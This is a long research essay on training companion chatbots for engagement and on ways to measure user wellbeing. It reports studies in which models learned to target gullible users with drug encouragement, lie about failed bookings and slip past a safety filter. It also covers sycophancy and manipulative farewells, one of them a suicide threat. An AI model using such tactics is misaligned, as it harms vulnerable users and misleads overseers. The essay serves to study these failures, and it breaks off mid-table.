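At first, all the simulated users gave feedback that a chatbot could exploit. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging drug use, telling users that failed bookings had gone through, and agreeing with extreme political views. It also learned to leave out the dangers of a risky choice, because these simulated users were happier and gave better feedback after taking the risk.

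Not everyone in therapy would realistically approve of being encouraged to take drugs, so the researchers reduced the share of users who would to 2% in that setting. The model still learned to encourage drug use among those users, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. It could tell them apart because each conversation began with background about the user. In most of these tests, the susceptible users' background hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the effect persisted when the researchers removed that hint.

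As measured by the reward, this is good personalisation. A model scores highest by learning which users to encourage (the 2%) and which to discourage (the 98%), because treating everyone the same way would lose points with one of the groups. A companion chatbot that remembers months of conversation would have far more information for telling users apart than the short descriptions in the experiment provided.

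The researchers tried two main remedies, and neither worked reliably. First, they mixed standard safety examples into the training, up to 75% of the data, but this reduced the harmful behaviour only a little. Second, they had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before each round of training, which often reduced the harmful behaviour. In the therapy and politics settings, this filter caught much of the harmful material, but the model could still learn to behave harmfully from the borderline conversations that got through. In the booking setting, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead began to talk users out of their trips, for instance by raising doubts about the weather in New York. The filter often missed this because a remark about the weather looks harmless.

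Ordinary safety tests also missed much of the problem. The trained models often scored about the same as the original on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, and when only 2% of users were susceptible, there was no difference. Adding safety examples improved the scores, even though the therapy chatbot was still harming the users it had learned to target.

When a trained model wrote out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified the harmful reply as good for the user. The training had never used such reasoning, so the reward could not have shaped it directly. A company therefore can't use its chatbot's explanations to check whether the chatbot serves users' wellbeing.

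The main weakness of these experiments is that the users were simulated and the researchers decided in advance what would please them. The experiments therefore show what this kind of training can produce, not how often it happens in real products. The model was also small, although the researchers got similar results with Google's Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. The reward was approval within one or two turns rather than retention, a difference that is important for the defence of engagement.

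### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

A few months later, a milder but related problem appeared in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using every week. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that turned out to be very sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's written instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and started restoring the previous version the next day.

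OpenAI said the update had included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that user feedback can favour agreeable replies. Its early assessment was that this signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal that was limiting sycophancy. OpenAI did not publish an experiment isolating the effect of the new signal, so this is weaker evidence than Meta's comparison of three otherwise identical models.

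The way the update passed its tests is at least as worrying. Automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy, and the company gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' unease. It later called this the wrong decision.

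If a chatbot flatters people and the company then asks those people whether they like it, the test will miss the same problem the training missed. A further check is useful only if it relies on something other than users' approval. In this case, that check came from a few employees who suspected, without firm evidence, that something was wrong.

### How companion apps answer a goodbye

When a user says goodbye, they have told the chatbot they want to leave, but the company usually earns more if they stay. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how popular companion apps respond to goodbyes and how those responses affect users.

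The researchers first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three sets of real conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% contained a farewell, and the share was higher in longer conversations. They then tested six apps with 200 farewells each. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the chatbot and then sent a line such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers read each reply and judged whether it was emotionally manipulative.

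Across five of the six apps, 37.4% of the replies to a user's farewell were manipulative. The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness companion run by a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others included claiming to need the user, demanding an answer, hinting at something the user would miss, and describing physical restraint. A few replies ignored the farewell.

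Some of these categories are broad. A friend might ask "You're leaving already?" without any wish to manipulate. The stranger examples are harder to excuse. In one, a chatbot described grabbing the user by the arm and told them they weren't going.

The researchers then tested the effect of such replies on 1,161 American adults, who talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes and sent it a farewell. Some got a plain goodbye and others got one of five manipulative replies. All could leave whenever they liked. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these replies and rated, on a scale up to 100, how likely they would be to stop using an app that sent it.

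| Reply to the farewell | Further messages sent | Intention to quit the app |
|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | 0.23 | 45.6 |
| "One more thing" before the user goes | 3.60 | 43.0 |
| Physical restraint | 1.59 | 73.8 |
| Pressure to answer | 1.46 | 60.2 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 47.9 |
| Claiming to need the user | 0.93 | 70.0 |

Every tactic kept people longer than the plain goodbye did. Enjoyment did not explain the difference. People told there was one more thing stayed mainly out of curiosity, while the other tactics made some people angry enough to argue. In a sample of those who kept writing, about three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, many of them politely.

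Part of the effect may come from the comparison with a plain goodbye, which gives people nothing to answer, while a promise of one more thing invites them to ask what it is. A friendly question might also have kept them for another message or two. The commercial lesson still holds, though. The tactic that kept people longest did not increase their intention to quit, while the needy and coercive ones increased it a lot.

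The audit tested only short conversations in new accounts or new chats. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) found similar behaviour in longer relationships. The researchers interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion between the ages of 18 and 25, most of whom shared parts of their chat logs. Companions coaxed them to keep talking, claimed to need their care and begged for their love. One threatened suicide when its user suggested ending the relationship. The researchers recruited partly from people who had posted about their relationships online, so the study can't show how common this behaviour is.

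Newer models don't have to behave this way. *CompanionSafe* (2026), a set of safety tests for AI companions, includes a conversation in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite doesn't try to stop a user who wants to leave.

### Reward, persona or imitation

Training for engagement may explain why companion apps discourage users from leaving, but there are at least two other possible explanations. The text that defines the character may call for a jealous or needy partner. Or the model may be imitating how people react when someone leaves, such as by asking "so soon?" or, in novels, seizing the other person by the arm.

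The best evidence that the reward causes these behaviors comes from comparing versions of the same model. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, the model behaved well until training on exploitable feedback began. In Han and colleagues' experiments, goodbyes increased as the weight on hearts increased. So a reward can make a model manipulative and can change how conversations end. But neither experiment rewarded retention, and neither produced a chatbot that tries to keep users from leaving. Training on a label for whether the user writes back would probably discourage clean goodbyes, but this is an inference from how the label works and has not yet been shown by experiment.

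The farewell audit fits this explanation only partly. Chai, which published the most detailed account of training for engagement, had the lowest rate of clinging replies among the five apps that produced any. The company may have changed its training in the two years between the two studies, and the no-retry label may have discouraged replies that irritated users. Still, if rewards explained everything, we would expect a higher rate.

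The persona explanation is plausible for PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, where the researchers chose popular characters at random. Grabbing someone's arm, described in asterisks, looks like role-play, and some users may have wanted that. De Freitas and colleagues leave the cause open because Flourish's makers could have achieved its clean result through instructions, training or both.

Persona text can't be the whole explanation, because general-purpose assistants behave in related ways without it. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 recent models, none given a companion role, on 969 opening messages taken or rewritten from real conversations. On the messages chosen to test for each fault, the models presented themselves as a substitute for human company 63% of the time and flattered the user 54% of the time. These rates are much higher than in ordinary use because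 the researchers selected messages that tend to provoke such behaviour.

In the same study, xAI's Grok went from breaking 67.3% of the rules to 13.8% in 19 months, while the openly available models from DeepSeek and Alibaba stayed around 60%. Imitation alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference, because all these models learned from enormous amounts of human writing. Most of the difference must come from how the companies trained or configured them. Grok's latest version came out after the researchers had published the test messages, but it also did well on conversations they had kept private.

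Models probably first pick up these behaviours by imitating human text. The goodbyes that Meta's model overused were ordinary human goodbyes, and rewarding heart reactions only made them more frequent. The clingy farewells probably arose in a similar way. The training text contains thousands of reluctant partings, a romantic persona makes them more probable, and a reward for continued conversation would favour them over a simple "good night". Williams and colleagues note that even for sycophancy, which researchers have studied much more, it remains unclear how much comes from reward training and how much from the original text.

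An experiment could separate the effects of imitation, the persona text and the reward. A company would take one model before and after training for engagement, give each version both a neutral persona and a needy one, and send the same farewells to all four combinations. If the model clings with a neutral persona before engagement training, imitation is enough to cause clinging. If only the needy persona produces clinging, the persona text is responsible. If clinging increases after training with both personas, the reward is also responsible. Any company with logs like Chai's or Meta's could run this test in a few days, but none of these studies did.

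The remedy depends on the answer. The persona's writer can remove a line about jealousy in a minute, and a company can forbid the chatbot from making users feel guilty when they leave. But if the reward is the cause, each new round of training will again reward the behavior that the rule forbids, and Williams and colleagues' booking chatbot shows how a model may then learn a form of pressure that the rule doesn't cover.

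### Would retention over months punish manipulation?

People who think engagement is a good target can reasonably reply that most of these results involve short-term rewards. A thumbs-up takes a second, and a few extra messages after a goodbye are worth very little to a company that loses the customer a week later. If the company instead rewarded retention over months, it should lose more from manipulation than it gains, because people leave companions that manipulate them. Xiaoice's designers averaged expected CPS over months for a similar reason. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the withdrawn update, OpenAI also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

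Some of the evidence supports this. Of the three labels Irvine and colleagues compared in their experiments, the one that produced the longest conversations retained the fewest users. In the farewell study, people said they would be more likely to quit an app if its replies claimed to need them or wouldn't let them go. A company that watched retention closely would probably remove those replies.

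A company that selects for long-term retention would have no reason to remove the most effective farewell tactic, the promise of "one more thing", which increased further messages about fifteenfold without changing people's intention to quit. Such selection weeds out manipulation that people notice and resent, but tends to keep the kinds they don't notice, or don't mind enough to leave over. The farewell study measured only what people said about an imaginary app, and real departures might differ. Noticing manipulation may also not be enough to resist it. *AI Watchdog* (2026), in a review of research on manipulative design, notes that people who recognise such design still report that it influences them.

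Retention is also an average, so it may barely change if the harm falls on very few people. Suppose a company tests a new model on 10,000 new users, of whom 1,000 would normally still be active after a month. If 2% of users are susceptible to manipulation, that is 200 people, about 20 of whom would normally stay. Even if the new model drives all 20 away, the count falls only to 980, and two groups of this size often differ by 40 or more by chance. If the model instead makes the susceptible users dependent and 60 of them stay, the count rises to 1,040, which the company would see as an improvement if it noticed the change.

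That second case is the deeper problem, because a person who has come to depend on a chatbot may not leave it even if it is bad for them. Xiaoice's months-long averages did not account for this either. A companion can also make leaving painful, as one in Chen and Hiniker's study did by threatening suicide.

Social media companies have already tried this remedy. Their recommendation systems first aimed at clicks and likes, and later, when the companies saw the drawbacks, at long-term value. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) observe in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* that companies mostly measured this value as retention or sustained engagement, and argue that such measures often failed to reduce problems like addiction and weakened relationships, and sometimes made them worse. The comparison isn't exact, because a chatbot converses with its users and can remember details of their lives,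 but those differences seem more likely to increase dependence than to reduce it.

Retention is also hard to train on directly. To measure day-30 retention, Chai had to keep the same chatbot running for the same users for a month. Han and colleagues warn that retention is hard for a reward model to predict, since it may have little to do with any particular reply. When Williams and colleagues tried to train over as few as ten steps, the training became unstable. For now, companies will probably train on quick signals and check retention afterwards. As another fairly cheap check, they could ask a sample of their most loyal users whether they want to spend as much time in the app as they do.

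## User wellbeing as the target, and how it could be measured

Asking loyal users whether they want to spend so much time in an app only makes sense if something matters besides how much they use it. A company could go further and make users' wellbeing the target, so that a new version of the chatbot counts as better only if its users' lives go better.

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that AI companies should offer at least one opt-in mode trained and tested for long-term wellbeing. People trust therapists and mentors partly because they will say unwelcome things, and training a system on immediate approval does little to encourage this. One of their examples is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer the first time. After weeks of such replies, the user may have put off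 looking honestly at the situation, although no single reply was bad enough for anyone to mark it down.

Anderson and colleagues use "wellbeing" to mean how much an interaction supports a person's life over the longer term, rather than how it affects their mood. An athlete can be in pain during training and still be better off for it. A companion with this target would therefore sometimes make a conversation less pleasant, and it might lose users to companions that never do.

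### Socioaffective alignment

*Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) explains why user wellbeing is a difficult target. It defines socioaffective alignment as aligning AI systems with human goals while accounting for how the system and the user's social and psychological life influence each other. Most alignment methods assume that a person's goals exist before the conversation starts and that the person's feedback is an independent check on whether the system meets them. A long relationship can change both the goals and the feedback. Someone who came to practise small talk may, six months later, want only the chatbot's company, and may rate its replies highly out of fondness.

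This makes possible what Kirk and colleagues call social reward hacking. In ordinary reward hacking, a system earns its reward in a way its designers didn't intend, like a cleaning robot that knocks over vases to have more mess to clean up. In the social version, the system's social and emotional cues shape what the user wants and perceives in ways that raise a short-term reward, such as conversation length or ratings, but harm the user's long-term wellbeing. The clingy farewells of companion apps would fit this definition if a reward produced them. Kirk and colleagues think the problem may be most worrying when nobody intends it, because it is then hard to notice.

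Kirk and colleagues use self-determination theory, a psychological account of motivation, to describe what a companion should protect. The theory holds that people have three basic needs: competence (being able to master things), autonomy (making choices that are their own) and relatedness (feeling that they belong and are connected to others). Kirk and colleagues attach a dilemma to each need.

The dilemma about competence is a choice between present and later benefit. For example, a user who has quarrelled with her brother wants a chatbot to write her apology tonight. Asking her to write a draft first may annoy her, but it may also help her get better at apologising.

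A companion's influence makes it difficult to assess a user's autonomy. A companion that knows him well could help him make decisions he is happy with. But people take advice more readily from those they feel close to, so it may be hard to tell whether a decision is still his own.

The last dilemma is between a user's ties to the chatbot and their ties to other people. A companion chatbot can ease loneliness and so meet part of the need for relatedness. But users who grow accustomed to a companion that never objects may become worse at living with people who do.

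The three needs are a useful list of things a mood score would miss. They don't determine how much comfort tonight is worth giving up for more confidence next year, a question Kirk and colleagues leave open. A company also has to decide how to measure "relatedness" before it can train or compare chatbots on it.

### What a company could measure

The OECD (2025) guidelines, written for national statistics offices, divide subjective wellbeing into affect (how people feel), life evaluation (how they judge their lives) and eudaimonia (whether they find what they do worthwhile and feel competent and autonomous). Measures also differ in how long they take to produce a result, which is equally important for a chatbot company.

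| Meaning of "wellbeing" | Example of an instrument | Time until the result |
|---|---|---|
| Mood after a chat | Ratings of feeling just before and after each conversation | Minutes |
| Satisfaction on reflection | A follow-up question about regret or progress towards a goal | Days or weeks |
| Loneliness or life satisfaction | UCLA-8, WHO-5 or the Satisfaction with Life Scale | A month or more |
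| Outcomes other people can observe | A diary of how the user spends time, and with whom | Months |

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which participants rated their mood immediately before and after every chat for a month. These ratings are the easiest wellbeing measure to use in training because they arrive quickly and each is tied to a particular conversation. They are also noisy, because mood depends on the day of the week and what happened at work.

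These surveys are also easy to game. A chatbot that learned when the survey appears could compliment the user just before it. Subtracting the earlier rating from the later one doesn't fully solve this. If the app contacts people when they are at their lowest, many of them will feel better half an hour later whatever the chatbot does. Sending the survey at random times, away from any chat, would help, but researchers could no longer tell which conversation made the difference.

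**Satisfaction on reflection.** Anderson and colleagues suggest asking willing users, days or weeks after a conversation, about matters such as regret, clarity and progress towards their goals. This would help identify flattering advice that felt good at the time but turned out badly. The answers also depend on memory and luck, since someone can get good advice about a job interview and still be rejected. A chatbot could improve its score by persuading users that things had gone well, or by steering them towards modest goals that they could easily meet.

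**Loneliness and life satisfaction.** Psychologists have tested questionnaires on loneliness and life satisfaction over many years. At the start and end of the month, the trial by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues measured loneliness with the UCLA-8, general wellbeing with the WHO-5, depression and anxiety with the PHQ-GAD-4, and social ties with the Lubben-6. The Lubben-6 covers contact with family and friends, so Mei and Jun, the two invented users with the same CPS, would probably answer it differently.

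One compliment changes scores on these scales less easily, but the chatbot is only a small part of what affects them. A bereavement or a new boyfriend can easily have a larger effect. A companion chatbot could also lower a user's loneliness score because the user counts it as company when answering. Whether that counts as curing the loneliness or gaming the scale depends on what one thinks a companion is for.

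**Observable outcomes.** A person's friends can tell whether she still comes to dinner, even though they can't report how satisfied she is with her life, and the OECD rules out answers given on someone else's behalf. *Relational Co-Adaptation in Emotionally Supportive AI* (Shi, 2026) proposes judging companions partly by users' "relational capacity", which includes whether they keep up their human relationships and how well they tolerate other people's emotional demands. The time-use diaries that the OECD recommends for studying mood already record who was with the person during each activity.

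Behaviour is harder to fake than an opinion, but it can be difficult to interpret. For example, someone who sees less of a bullying relative may be doing better. And if the company rewards the chatbot when users go out in the evening, it may learn to nag people into going to parties they hate.

A company would do best to combine measures that fail in different ways. If users' mood after chats improves but they spend fewer evenings with friends, the company has a reason to look more closely that neither measure would have given it alone.

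### Alignment myopia

Current training uses almost only the fastest of these measures. Denton and colleagues use "alignment myopia" for a narrow focus on what users prefer in the moment, with too little attention to later consequences. An annotator may take only a few seconds to choose between two replies, and can't see whether the warmer one would make the user slightly more dependent if repeated a hundred times.

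Waiting for the later consequence also creates a credit-assignment problem, because it is unclear which actions caused the result. A loneliness questionnaire at the end of Jun's three months would give the company one score for all 8,280 of the chatbot's replies, and that score would depend mostly on the rest of his life. A heart or a thumbs-up applies to one reply and arrives at once, so training tends to rely on it.

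Denton and colleagues add that studies that follow people for months rarely influence the models. Diaries and repeated surveys are hard to run on a large scale, and their results usually appear after a company has finished the model. Training a model on written principles instead of preferences doesn't remove the problem, because developers still mostly apply the principles to isolated replies.

Recent work at Meta shows how short the measurement horizons are in practice. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for predicting how changes to a deployed assistant will affect engagement. Its model predicts whether a user will start a new session within six hours of the last one ending, so a user who comes back after a full night's sleep is counted as a failure. The system then converts the model's scores into a forecast of engagement in Meta's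 seven-day experiments. In 113 later comparisons, its forecasts never showed a significant change in the wrong direction, while the raw scores did so 31 times.

Li and colleagues' result is encouraging because it shows that, with enough past experiments, a company can learn to predict a slower outcome from a faster one. The same approach could in principle predict loneliness after six months, if a company had collected the data. However, the assistant they studied is not a companion, and they don't claim to measure wellbeing.

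### How to use an outcome that arrives late

The simplest method is for the company to run an A/B test for six months and then send both groups the same questionnaire. It can also run a holdout, in which a small random group keeps the old version while everyone else moves to the new one. Both methods assign users at random, so job losses and winter weather should affect the two groups about equally.

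For a large app, the noise is manageable. If answers on a scale have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and the company wants to detect a difference of $\delta$ between versions, it needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

people in each group to have an 80% chance of finding it. Suppose life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, has a standard deviation of 2, and the company cares about a change of 0.1. It then needs about 6,400 answers per version. That is a lot for a university and very little for an app with millions of users.

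Other online companies have experience with long experiments. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with 26 experts, mostly from online platforms. In one of its examples, Facebook gave less weight to quality signals, such as those against clickbait, when choosing what to show a random group of users. These users were more active than others after a month but less active after two years. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, viewing time fell at first but was higher than in the comparison group after three months.

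The workshop's participants thought such reversals were rare, though more common for changes to content quality. But their experience was mainly with engagement and revenue, so it is weak evidence about how often a chatbot's effect on wellbeing reverses.

#### Predicting the result early

If six months is too long to wait, a company can try to predict the outcome with a surrogate index. Let $Y$ be a user's wellbeing after six months, $S$ a set of early signals, such as mood and hours of use in the first week, and $X$ what the company knew about the user beforehand. From past users, it estimates

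$$\mu(S, X) = E[\,Y \mid S, X\,]$$

which is the average later wellbeing of people with those early signals and that background. It then runs a new experiment for a week, calculates $\mu$ for every user and compares the averages of the two versions.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three assumptions behind this method. Which version a user gets must be as good as random, given what the company knows about the users. The version must affect the later outcome only through the early signals. And the relationship between the early signals and the later outcome must be the same for new users as for past ones.

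Random assignment satisfies the first assumption, but a companion could easily violate the others. If a new version slowly replaces a user's friends, the harm may not appear in the first week's data. Sociability may also explain the past relationship, if sociable people both wrote cheerful messages in their first week and were less lonely six months later. A version that gets everyone to write cheerfully would then lower predicted loneliness without making anyone less lonely. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes the worst case, the surrogate paradox, in which a change raises short-term engagement but lowers long-term retention.

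The method has worked for commercial outcomes. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), estimates from a surrogate index were indistinguishable from estimates based on actual 18-month revenue once the first month of data was available. Sigerson and colleagues' participants preferred a simpler predictor, the early value of the outcome itself, and found it hard to beat. For a companion, that would mean using loneliness after one week to predict loneliness after six months. This seems risky because the novelty of a companion may wear off. In Kirk, Davidson and colleagues' trial, the improvement in mood from a friendlier chatbot shrank over the month.

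Goodhart's law applies to these predictions too. One workshop participant gave the example of a company that finds a link between engagement on day 7 and on day 60, and sends everyone a notification every seven days. Day-7 engagement rises, but it no longer predicts day-60 engagement well. The company needs some long experiments to find out whether its index still works. According to Sigerson and colleagues, few companies have enough of these experiments to build an index from them alone.

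#### Turning the result into training

Anderson and colleagues describe three kinds of training signal, each requiring more resources than the last. The first scores each reply for features that psychologists associate with wellbeing, such as inviting the user to consider another person's perspective. The second uses a model that predicts from an unfinished conversation how things will turn out for the user. The third compares whole conversations by what happened afterwards, for instance by ranking them higher if users later regretted them less.

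*RLHS* (2025) tries to avoid the wait for long-term outcomes by simulating them. Before evaluators rate a piece of advice, they see a simulated account of its consequences. In tests where a model advised users on choosing a product, this training left users better off than training on immediate feedback, and they remained satisfied. But the consequences of choosing a product are fairly predictable, and nobody can yet simulate a year of friendship with a chatbot well enough to train on the result.

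For now, long-run wellbeing is probably more useful for choosing between finished versions of the chatbot than for scoring individual replies, because comparing versions doesn't require deciding which of Jun's 8,280 replies caused the harm.

### Objections to measuring wellbeing

#### Users' standards may shift

A companion chatbot may change the standard by which its users judge their lives. Shi argues that users can come to compare human relationships with a chatbot that is always patient and available, which makes those relationships seem like hard work. Such a user might report high satisfaction with a life she would once have found lonely.

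Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, express the problem mathematically. Let $\theta_t$ stand for a person's preferences, beliefs and emotions at time $t$, and let $R_{\theta_t}$ be the value that the person, in that state, gives to what the system does. A system could maximise either of these totals:

$$U_{\text{current}} = \sum_{t} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) \qquad U_{\text{initial}} = \sum_{t} R_{\theta_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

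Here $s_t$ is the situation and $a_t$ is the system's action. The left formula evaluates each step by the person's views at the time, while the right one uses the views they started with for every step.

In their example, a system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob doesn't want this, so the first step scores −100. Once converted, he likes conspiracy theories, so each later step scores +100. The total over three steps is +100, and a system that maximises $U_{\text{current}}$ will convert him. A longer horizon, the usual fix for myopia, raises the total from converting him. Judging every step by Bob's initial views prevents the conversion, but it would also hold a user to unhealthy beliefs that he was about to outgrow.

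Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing between a person's earlier and later views. All eight either reward some undesirable influence or are so cautious that the system often does nothing. They remain fairly hopeful, because people manage to help each other acceptably without having solved this problem. A company could try to do the same by asking users at the start what they want from the companion, asking again later, and investigating any large change. Users' diaries will show changes that satisfaction scores may miss, such as when a user who wanted more friends no longer wants any.

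A related objection is that one person's 7 out of 10 may be another's 5. The OECD acknowledges this criticism in an annex to its guidelines, and points to several rebuttals and to statistical methods that correct for differences in how people use a scale. The problem is even smaller when comparing two versions of a chatbot, because random assignment spreads strict and generous raters evenly between them. Random assignment doesn't help, though, if one version changes how its users rate.

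#### The people who answer may be different

Long studies lose participants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached only 439 of them (37%) about a year later. If the missing users are those the chatbot harmed, or those who got better and moved on, the remaining answers will be misleading.

Suppose 900 of a chatbot's 1,000 users rate their lives at 7 and the other 100 at 4, for an average of 6.7. A new version makes those 100 more miserable, and they would now rate their lives at 2, but they delete the app and ignore the survey. The average among people who reply rises to 7.0, while the average across all 1,000 falls to 6.5.

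The remedy is to survey everyone assigned to each version, including those who left, and to pay them for answering. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues kept 89% of their participants for the whole month. If one version still has many more missing answers than the other, the company can calculate how bad those answers would have to be to reverse the result. Adding more users alone won't reduce the bias from missing answers.

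#### The data are sensitive

Answers about depression and loneliness are health information, and a companion chatbot company may already hold years of intimate conversations. It could use a loneliness score to improve the chatbot, or to find the customers least likely to cancel. Anderson and colleagues reply that companies should collect as little as possible and only from people who opt in. They add that training on engagement also affects users' lives, without anyone checking. An outside body could reduce the risk further by keeping the individual answers and giving the company only the average for each version of the chatbot.

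Surveying only users who consent protects their privacy, but it makes selective reply worse, because people who volunteer for a wellbeing survey may differ from those who don't. A company can make a fair comparison between versions of the chatbot by randomly assigning the volunteers to them, but it would still learn little about a user like Jun if he never volunteers.

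## Replika and the promise of a companion that is good for its users

Luka, a San Francisco company, promised that its companion app Replika would make users feel better long before researchers proposed ways to train a chatbot for wellbeing. Luka also sold romance by subscription, so its record shows how well a company fulfills such a promise when it has other reasons to keep users attached.

### How Luka built and sold Replika

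Replika grew out of a memorial chatbot, according to PC Gamer's *A chatbot with roots in a dead artist's memorial*. After her friend Roman Mazurenko, an artist, died, Luka's founder Eugenia Kuyda used his old text messages to make a chatbot that wrote like him. Luka launched Replika as a companion for the general public in 2017. Reuters' *Italy's data watchdog fines AI company Replika's developer $5.6 million* (2025) reports that the company marketed the "virtual friend" as able to improve people's emotional wellbeing.

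Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), a decision by Italy's data protection authority, describes the promise in more detail. Replika would help users understand their feelings, track their moods, learn coping skills, reduce anxiety and work towards goals such as socialising and finding love. Users could set it up as a friend, therapist, romantic partner or mentor. As with the "rebound" that Li wanted Xiaoice to be, the company could lose users if Replika succeeded by this standard.

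Replika's makers apparently did not plan for romance. TheGamer reports that Kuyda told Vice the company noticed only in 2018 that people were using Replika for romantic relationships, and at first wanted to stop it. Users changed the company's mind by saying that these conversations helped with loneliness and sadness, according to The Decoder's *Replika reveals a fundamental chatbot dilemma by censoring erotic chats*. *Replika in the Metaverse* reports that Kuyda later defended such relationships on British radio, saying they were important to many users, including people with disabilities who needed a connection.

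That is a fairly good wellbeing argument, but Luka also charged for romantic content, as it told the Italian regulator in 2023. Kuyda said that Luka had never "positioned" Replika as an app for sexual role-play, but users collected advertisements that suggested otherwise, including one that promoted flirting and role-play. If a lonely person fell in love with the chatbot, that may have been a sign that it was helping, but the person was also likely to subscribe.

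### What Luka said it measured

Luka gave its fullest known account of Replika's training in a letter to the Italian regulator in May 2023. Users could react to a reply with "like", "dislike", "love", "funny", "meaningless" or "offensive", and rate a conversation as "happy", "neutral" or "sad". Luka combined this feedback with short pieces of the conversations for context, removed names and other identifying details, and used the result to refine its language model.

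Luka described the "happy" and "sad" buttons as feedback on satisfaction with the conversation, which makes them much closer to a thumbs-up than to a loneliness questionnaire. It described no way to tell whether a user was socialising more or had found love, although it advertised both.

Luka also said that it tested the model against "predefined criteria", but the regulator's published summary does not name them. The public record also doesn't show how much weight each training signal had, or whether Luka chose between versions by users' ratings, retention or subscriptions. Luka's stated target was wellbeing, but the known training signals recorded approval.

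Replika's clingy replies in the farewell audit are hard to reconcile with a promise to help people socialise. But they are only weak evidence of what Replika was rewarded for in training, because they may have come from its persona.

Luka also had some rules that did not depend on users' approval. It told the regulator that its filters looked for words and patterns associated with self-harm, insults or murder, and that the chatbot would respond to them by changing the subject or offering self-help resources. These rules addressed emergencies, so a user slowly withdrawing from other people would not have triggered them.

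### The student survey

The most striking evidence in Replika's favour comes from *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 1,006 adult students who had used Replika for more than a month. The researchers emailed people chosen at random from a list of the app's users and gave each participant a $20 gift card for completing the survey, which took 40 to 60 minutes.

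The answers date from late 2021, so the results describe an early version of the app, which combined a language model with scripted conversations. Clinical psychologists from UC Berkeley had written scripts for common therapeutic exchanges, and the app referred users who mentioned suicide or abuse to crisis lines. It was not designed to start intimate relationships, but two participants said its sexual conversations made them uncomfortable.

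The students were unusually lonely. On a standard scale, 90% counted as lonely and 43% as severely or very severely lonely, although 90% also felt they had medium or high support from other people. The researchers sorted the benefits students described in answers to open questions. About half described Replika as a friend or companion, 18.1% described something like therapy, and 23.6% reported changes in their lives, such as handling stress in a relationship better. Another 36.7% reported no benefit.

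Thirty students, or 3%, wrote without being asked about it that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. One of them wrote that on at least one occasion Replika had almost certainly been "solely responsible for me not taking my own life".

These accounts deserve to be taken seriously because the students know what they were thinking at the time. Nobody asked about this, so others may have had the same experience and not mentioned it. But the survey can't show how many suicides Replika prevented, because it had no comparison group and some of the thirty might have found another reason to stop. It also missed people who gave up on the app within a month and could not reach anyone who had died. Maples and colleagues warn of selection bias and call for further study.

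A chatbot that comforts many people can still respond badly in an emergency. A 2026 review, *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, cites the 3% alongside a test of 29 commercially available chatbot agents, none of which responded adequately to a crisis. The Italian regulator also mentions foreign press reports of self-harm associated with Replika, though these reports don't establish that the chatbot caused it.

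Maples and colleagues also looked for signs that time with the chatbot had displaced time with people. Among the students other than the thirty, 23% said that Replika had stimulated their human relationships and 8% said that it had displaced them. That ratio favours Replika, but the other 69% reported neither effect.

Displacement is also not always clearly bad. New York Magazine's *The Man of Your Dreams* describes a 30-year-old woman who left her boyfriend within two months of downloading Replika and called herself "happily retired from human relationships". She said she had been sexually abused, and that her companion had freed her from a lifetime of toxic relationships. She regarded the change as an escape, though a questionnaire about social contact would probably record it as a loss. Whether she was right depends a good deal on whether she might later have wanted, and found, a kinder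 partner.

### Three weeks of Replika or word games

A randomised trial avoids the survey's main weakness, because participants do not choose whether they get the chatbot. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) recruited 183 adults online and randomly assigned them either to chat with Replika for at least 10 minutes a day or to play New York Times word games, including Wordle, every day for 21 days. Participants sent in time-stamped screenshots as proof, and did their task on an average of 6.6 days a week. The study was completed by 155 people, 78 of them in the Replika group.

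| Outcome | Replika | Word games |
|---|---|---|
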